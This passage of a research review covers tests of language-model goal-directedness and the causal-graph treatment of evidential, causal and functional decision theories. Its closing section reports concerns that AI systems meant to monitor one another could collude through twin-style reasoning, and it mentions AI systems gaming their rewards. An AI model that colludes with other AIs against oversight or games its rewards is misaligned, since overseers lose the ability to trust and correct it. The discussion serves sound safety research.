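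A modeller who knew about the poor eyesight could include it in the graph, as an observation that is right 80% of the time. The short-sighted mouse always follows what it sees, so its score would rise to 0.69. It is much less clear how to draw a language model's weakness at planning or arithmetic as a variable. Everitt and his co-authors instead compare performance with what the system's abilities would allow:

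GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance within its abilities − random performance)

A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance. The short-sighted mouse scores 0.6 / 0.6 = 1, while the sharp-eyed one scores 0.6 / 1 = 0.6.

In March and April 2025, they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in Blocksworld, a simulated environment where a model stacks blocks by typing commands. They ran each task 30 times each with 3, 4 and 5 blocks. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. The first task was to build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks. The second was to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible. In the third, the model also had to build those towers, despite random disturbances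 and distracting text. The last task combined all of these.

To estimate ability, they tested each step separately, for example by asking only for the height of one block. They then simulated how well a model with those error rates would do on the whole task if it used its abilities fully.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and noted that it should probably measure again, but didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Neither built the two towers perfectly in the third task, but both scored very highly for goal-directedness on it because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance on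 the two-block tower, but not to the level its abilities would allow.

The models might have done worse on the larger tasks only because those tasks involved longer conversations. To check, the researchers led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when left to handle the whole task, so length was not the full explanation.

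The eight models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The method also infers ability from behaviour, so a model that makes little effort on the separate steps will seem less able than it is, and therefore more goal-directed. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues assume that short tasks need less motivation than long ones. They also measure only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model trained to give short answers might stop taking measurements early because it was pursuing brevity, which would be a conflict between goals rather than a lack of one.

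### Looking inside the system

A system's internal workings might reveal what it is pursuing when its behaviour can't. Xu and Rivera made an early attempt to use them in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024). They called a policy goal-directed if it is close to optimal for many reward functions that reward only a few states, and trained classifiers to recognise a rough analogue of this in the activations (internal signals) of the language model LLaMA-2-7B.

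Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such methods can work, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. To show this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task the network had learned. This classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

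The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because very different sets of weights can compute the same function, which makes raw weights hard to learn from. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that their choice of classifier may explain the result. Xu and Rivera's classifier instead used activations, which show what a network does with a particular input. Sorting points into two classes is also a doubtful example of a goal.

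Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined both kinds of evidence in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, move to a goal square through grids that varied in size and number of walls. The share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout.

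When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. Given two equally short routes, it took the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. A test that only checked whether the model reached the goal would hardly have detected the key's effect, since the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs without the door.

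To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that take the model's activations as input. The best probe identified about 70% to 75% of squares correctly. Its map was blurred and poor on walls, but it placed both the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. About 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on this decoded map, including 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. These mistakes may therefore reflect an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. MEG cannot distinguish inability from unwillingness in this way.

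The evidence that an inaccurate internal map explains the model's bad moves is suggestive at best. Such a map will make some bad moves look good by coincidence, and the real grid accounted for more of the model's moves than the decoded map did. The probes also show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. When Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the model was elsewhere, its choices changed only if they replaced the activations in every layer at once.

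Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found stronger causal evidence in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave the coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B prompts listing two to four subtasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another, whose combined output encodes the next subtask. They could obtain a matching description of a subtask from these heads more than 90% of the time, three tokens (roughly, word fragments) before the model began writing the code for it. When they inserted the same signal while the model was writing in a different programming language, the model carried out that subtask in the new language in about 87% of cases.

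This counts against the claim that goals leave no readable trace inside a network, at least for subtasks spelled out in the prompt. But Sen Sharma and colleagues also argue that, as the model writes, it repeatedly refers back to the instructions and compares them with the code so far to work out what is left to do, rather than carrying the goal forward. In that sense, Rajcic and Søgaard are partly right that a goal need not be entirely inside the agent, since much of it stays in the prompt here.

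## Decision theories as operations on a causal graph

Knowing what an agent wants is not enough to determine what it should do, because its choice can be evidence about things it does not affect. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A predictor who has been right in 99% of past cases has already put the million in the opaque box if they predicted one-boxing, and left it empty otherwise.

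MacDermott and colleagues draw this with ordinary variables for the decision D, the prediction P and the payoff U. Arrows run from D and P to U. No arrow runs from D to P, because the prediction came first, and none runs from P to D, because the agent cannot see the prediction. D and P are connected only through the agent's decision rule, D̃, which has arrows to D and to P̃, the mechanism of the prediction.

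### Three calculations

Evidential decision theory (EDT) conditions on the action, computing E[U | D = d]. This leaves two paths to U open: D → U, and the indirect path D ← D̃ → P̃ → P → U, along which the action is evidence about the prediction. The expected payoffs are

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

so an EDT agent one-boxes.

Causal decision theory (CDT) intervenes on the action, computing E[U | do(D = d)]. This cuts the arrow from D̃ to D, so only the path D → U stays open. If the agent thinks the opaque box is full with probability p, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so a CDT agent two-boxes.

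In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed functional decision theory (FDT). In MacDermott and colleagues' version, an FDT agent intervenes on the decision rule, computing E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]. Both paths to U now follow the arrows forwards, D̃ → D → U and D̃ → P̃ → P → U. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so the agent one-boxes.

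With these amounts of money, EDT and FDT agents one-box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) argues that someone could build a modestly accurate predictor today from ordinary statistical patterns, and that two-boxing would then be right. Neal thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the agent's thoughts. If the agent might be the simulation, its one-boxing could cause the box to be filled, so CDT would recommend one-boxing too. The graph above does not cover that case because it has no path from the action to the prediction.

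### When the agent can see the prediction

In the transparent version, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor has put in the million only if it predicted that the agent would one-box on seeing the million there. The graph gains an arrow from P to D.

Suppose the agent sees the million. EDT and CDT agents both condition on what they observe, and once P is known the indirect path is closed. They compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both boxes. (One sentence in the paper has CDT one-boxing here, but the argument and the paper's table both have it two-boxing.)

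An FDT agent does not condition on P. It compares whole rules:

- Take only the million if it is there, and otherwise take the thousand: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.
- Take both boxes whatever they hold: $11,000.

It therefore leaves the thousand even when it can see that the box is full. EDT and CDT agents would pay beforehand to bind themselves to the same rule. MacDermott and colleagues use the term "updatelessness" for acting this way without having bound oneself.

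This result requires two changes, choosing a rule instead of an action and ignoring the observation. If the agent chose a rule but still conditioned on seeing the million, it would compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and pick the rule of taking both. If it ignored the observation but still intervened on D, as in CDT, the intervention would cut the action off from the prediction, and taking both would again be worth $1,000 more.

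The wording of the problem also matters, because in some versions the predictor fills the second box if it predicts simply that the agent will one-box. An agent could then take both boxes whenever the second contains the million and only the second whenever it is empty. Every prediction would be wrong, so the predictor could not be 99% accurate. On the graph, the prediction and the decision would depend on each other, forming a cycle.

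MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making accurate predictions depend on the agent's decision rule. The predictor asks what the agent would do on seeing a full box. The contrary agent would take both boxes, so the predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent then takes only the empty box and gets nothing. The prediction about the full box is still correct, and the graph has no loops.

### A twin, and two meanings of causation

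In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays against a copy with the same source code. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1 million if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, while an EDT agent cooperates because cooperating is evidence that the twin will too.

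The effect of an agent's intervention on its rule depends on how the intervention is interpreted. On a physical reading, it changes only what this copy of the code compiles to. The shared source code is a common cause of both agents' rules, so intervening on one rule does not affect the other. On a logical reading, the intervention changes what the code compiles to wherever it runs, so the graph has an arrow from the agent's rule to the twin's. A CDT agent uses the physical model, so it would still defect if it chose rules instead of actions. An FDT agent uses the logical model and cooperates.

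MacDermott and colleagues combine these distinctions into six theories. In the table, Obs stands for whatever the agent observes before deciding.

| Theory | Expected utility | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[U ∣ D, Obs] | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | E[U ∣ do(D), Obs], physical model | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | E[U ∣ do(D), Obs], logical model | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
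| Updateless EDT | E[U ∣ D̃] | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | E[U ∣ do(D̃)], physical model | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | E[U ∣ do(D̃)], logical model | one box | one box | cooperate |

For updateful FDT, they suggest reversing the arrow between D̃ and D, so that choosing an action logically affects the rule. Updateful FDT matches EDT in all three problems here, but they expect the two to differ in some blackmail problems.

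Updateless CDT ignores observations, as its name suggests, but it also chooses a rule instead of an action. The second difference alone explains why it one-boxes in the original Newcomb's problem while CDT does not, since the agent there has no observation to ignore.

The taxonomy simplifies an earlier one by Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021). Garrabrant's has three axes: whether an agent is evidential or causal, whether it is updateful or updateless, and whether it thinks of itself as a physical object or as an algorithm. MacDermott and colleagues reduce the eight combinations to six because the third distinction seems not to matter to an evidential agent, for which evidence about what it will do is also evidence about what similar agents will do. In the same conversation, Garrabrant's colleague Abram Demski proposed splitting the third axis further,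 to separate controlling the actions of all one's copies from choosing a policy, which would make the ambiguity in "updateless" explicit. Demski also described updateful FDT as basically Yudkowsky's older timeless decision theory, although MacDermott and colleagues say they know of no earlier version.

### Where the models come from

An agent can learn what it needs for EDT by watching similar agents face the same problem. For CDT, it needs an experiment that assigns actions at random, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. For updateless CDT, the experiment must assign rules instead of actions. MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how an FDT agent would learn the effects of logical interventions.

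Yudkowsky and Soares had made the same concession. They compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but both outputs depend on the same sum. Their FDT agent intervenes on the output of its decision function for its current observation, while MacDermott and colleagues' version sets the whole decision rule. Both versions need someone to supply the graph of logical dependencies, and Yudkowsky and Soares call learning this graph "perhaps the largest open problem" for FDT.

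MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT could probably replace FDT, since it needs only observational data and seems to differ from FDT only on questionable problems. One such problem is the smoking lesion, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An FDT agent who enjoys smoking will smoke, but an updateless EDT agent may abstain because a policy of smoking is evidence of the lesion.

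Sjölander (2026) gives a reason to discount this example in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*: if everyone followed EDT or CDT, their theory and beliefs would fix their choices, so the lesion could not affect who smokes. Garrabrant likewise thinks that updateless EDT and CDT differ only for agents whose reasoning falls short of the Bayesian ideal, but adds that all real agents fall short of it. The substitute is therefore least certain for the agents that would actually use it.

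### Objections to FDT

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). William MacAskill followed with *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). The taxonomy makes it easier to see what each objection is aimed at.

Some objections target updatelessness. Schwarz imagines a blackmailer who demands $1 to keep a ruinous secret. An FDT agent refuses to pay, because agents who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls refusing insane for someone already being blackmailed.

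In MacAskill's more extreme example, an agent must take one of two boxes, Left or Right, and taking Right costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put a bomb in Left if it predicted the agent would take Right. The agent can see the bomb. EDT and CDT agents take Right and pay the $100. An FDT agent compares a near-certain loss of $100 with a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death, so it takes Left unless it counts that death as worse than losing $10²⁶. Updateless EDT gives the same answer, and so does updateless CDT if the predictor worked from the agent's own rule, so replacing logical causation with something better would not avoid this result.

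Demski replies that an agent should judge a rule by its expected utility before it makes any observation. On this view, complaining about the bomb is like losing a very favourable bet and concluding it was a bad bet. MacAskill objects that this would require someone who used to prefer avocado, but has since learned to prefer hummus, to choose avocado. The graphical definition helps Demski answer this objection, because a decision rule can depend on observations, and the best rule is to choose whichever food the person turns out to like. But it does not settle whether someone looking at a bomb should still care about the odds before seeing it.

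The example also doesn't specify which response the predictor was predicting, as one commenter on MacAskill's post noticed. If the predictor simulated an agent who saw no bomb, the prediction was about a different situation, and an updateless agent who sees a bomb can safely take Right. MacDermott and colleagues' definition requires predictions to depend on the rule, so anyone who poses a problem has to specify which response was predicted.

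Other objections concern logical causation. The output of a mathematical function could not have been different, so imagining a different output means supposing something mathematically false. Schwarz points out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, and asks why the agent should not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses differently. Intervening on D̃ in a physical model is close to that suggestion and is enough for Newcomb's problem, but in the twin case the arrow between the two rules raises the same difficulty.

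MacAskill doubts there is a fact about when to draw that arrow. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. Whether it runs the same algorithm as ours depends on what the minus sign means in that country. Demski accepts this as a serious challenge, but thinks we need facts about which algorithm a system runs anyway, to say which physical systems have minds.

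MacAskill also observes that a predictor need not model the agent. For example, Scots might tend to one-box and the English to two-box, and the predictor might look only at nationality. On a graph, nationality would influence both the rule and the prediction, with no arrow between them. Intervening on the rule would not change the prediction, so FDT and updateless CDT agents would two-box. MacAskill regards this as a failure because one-boxing was supposed to be the point of FDT, while Demski doubts that one-boxing is right here. An updateless EDT agent would one-box if the correlation were strong enough, unless its prior already included its nationality. This is a problem for the proposed substitute, because the case seems well-defined.

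One of Schwarz's cases depends on both features of FDT. In it, an agent is glad to exist but would be miserable with children, and its father faced the same choice and used FDT. An FDT agent has children, because if FDT recommended against having them, the agent would probably never have been born. An updateful FDT agent takes its own existence as given and doesn't have children. An updateless CDT agent doesn't have them either, because its rule has no physical effect on its father's rule.

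Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers end up richer. Schwarz and MacAskill reply that this depends on how one measures success. Among agents already facing a full transparent box, those who take both boxes do better. Sjölander instead scores a theory by the average payoff people would get if a policymaker could make everyone follow it. By that measure, with the usual amounts in Newcomb's problem, CDT beats EDT only if switching everyone from EDT to CDT raises the probability of a two-boxing prediction by less than 0.1 percentage points. CDT would win if the predictor looked only at traits like age that the switch leaves unchanged, but not if the predictor could detect how people decide. The result therefore depends on whether the graph has an arrow from D̃ to P̃. MacDermott and colleagues assume it does when they draw Newcomb's problem.

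### Incentives of AI systems

MacDermott and colleagues argue that we should know what good decision-making is before delegating decisions to AI systems. They also warn that safety proposals that rely on AI systems policing one another could fail if the systems reason their way to cooperation, as the twins do. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that recent language models almost always defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but switch to cooperating when their stated similarity to the other player passes a threshold between 60% and 80%.

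They therefore propose extending incentive analysis to agents that do not follow CDT, but nobody appears to have published such an extension. The original test comes from Everitt and colleagues, who proved that a diagram with a single decision allows an incentive to control a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to the utility. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a training method to stop AI systems gaming their rewards over several steps, still uses this test.

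The extension would matter in Newcomb's problem. The existing test finds no incentive to influence the prediction P, because no directed path runs from the decision D through P to U. A test designed for FDT agents would presumably start from the decision rule D̃ and find an incentive, since a path runs from D̃ through P to U.
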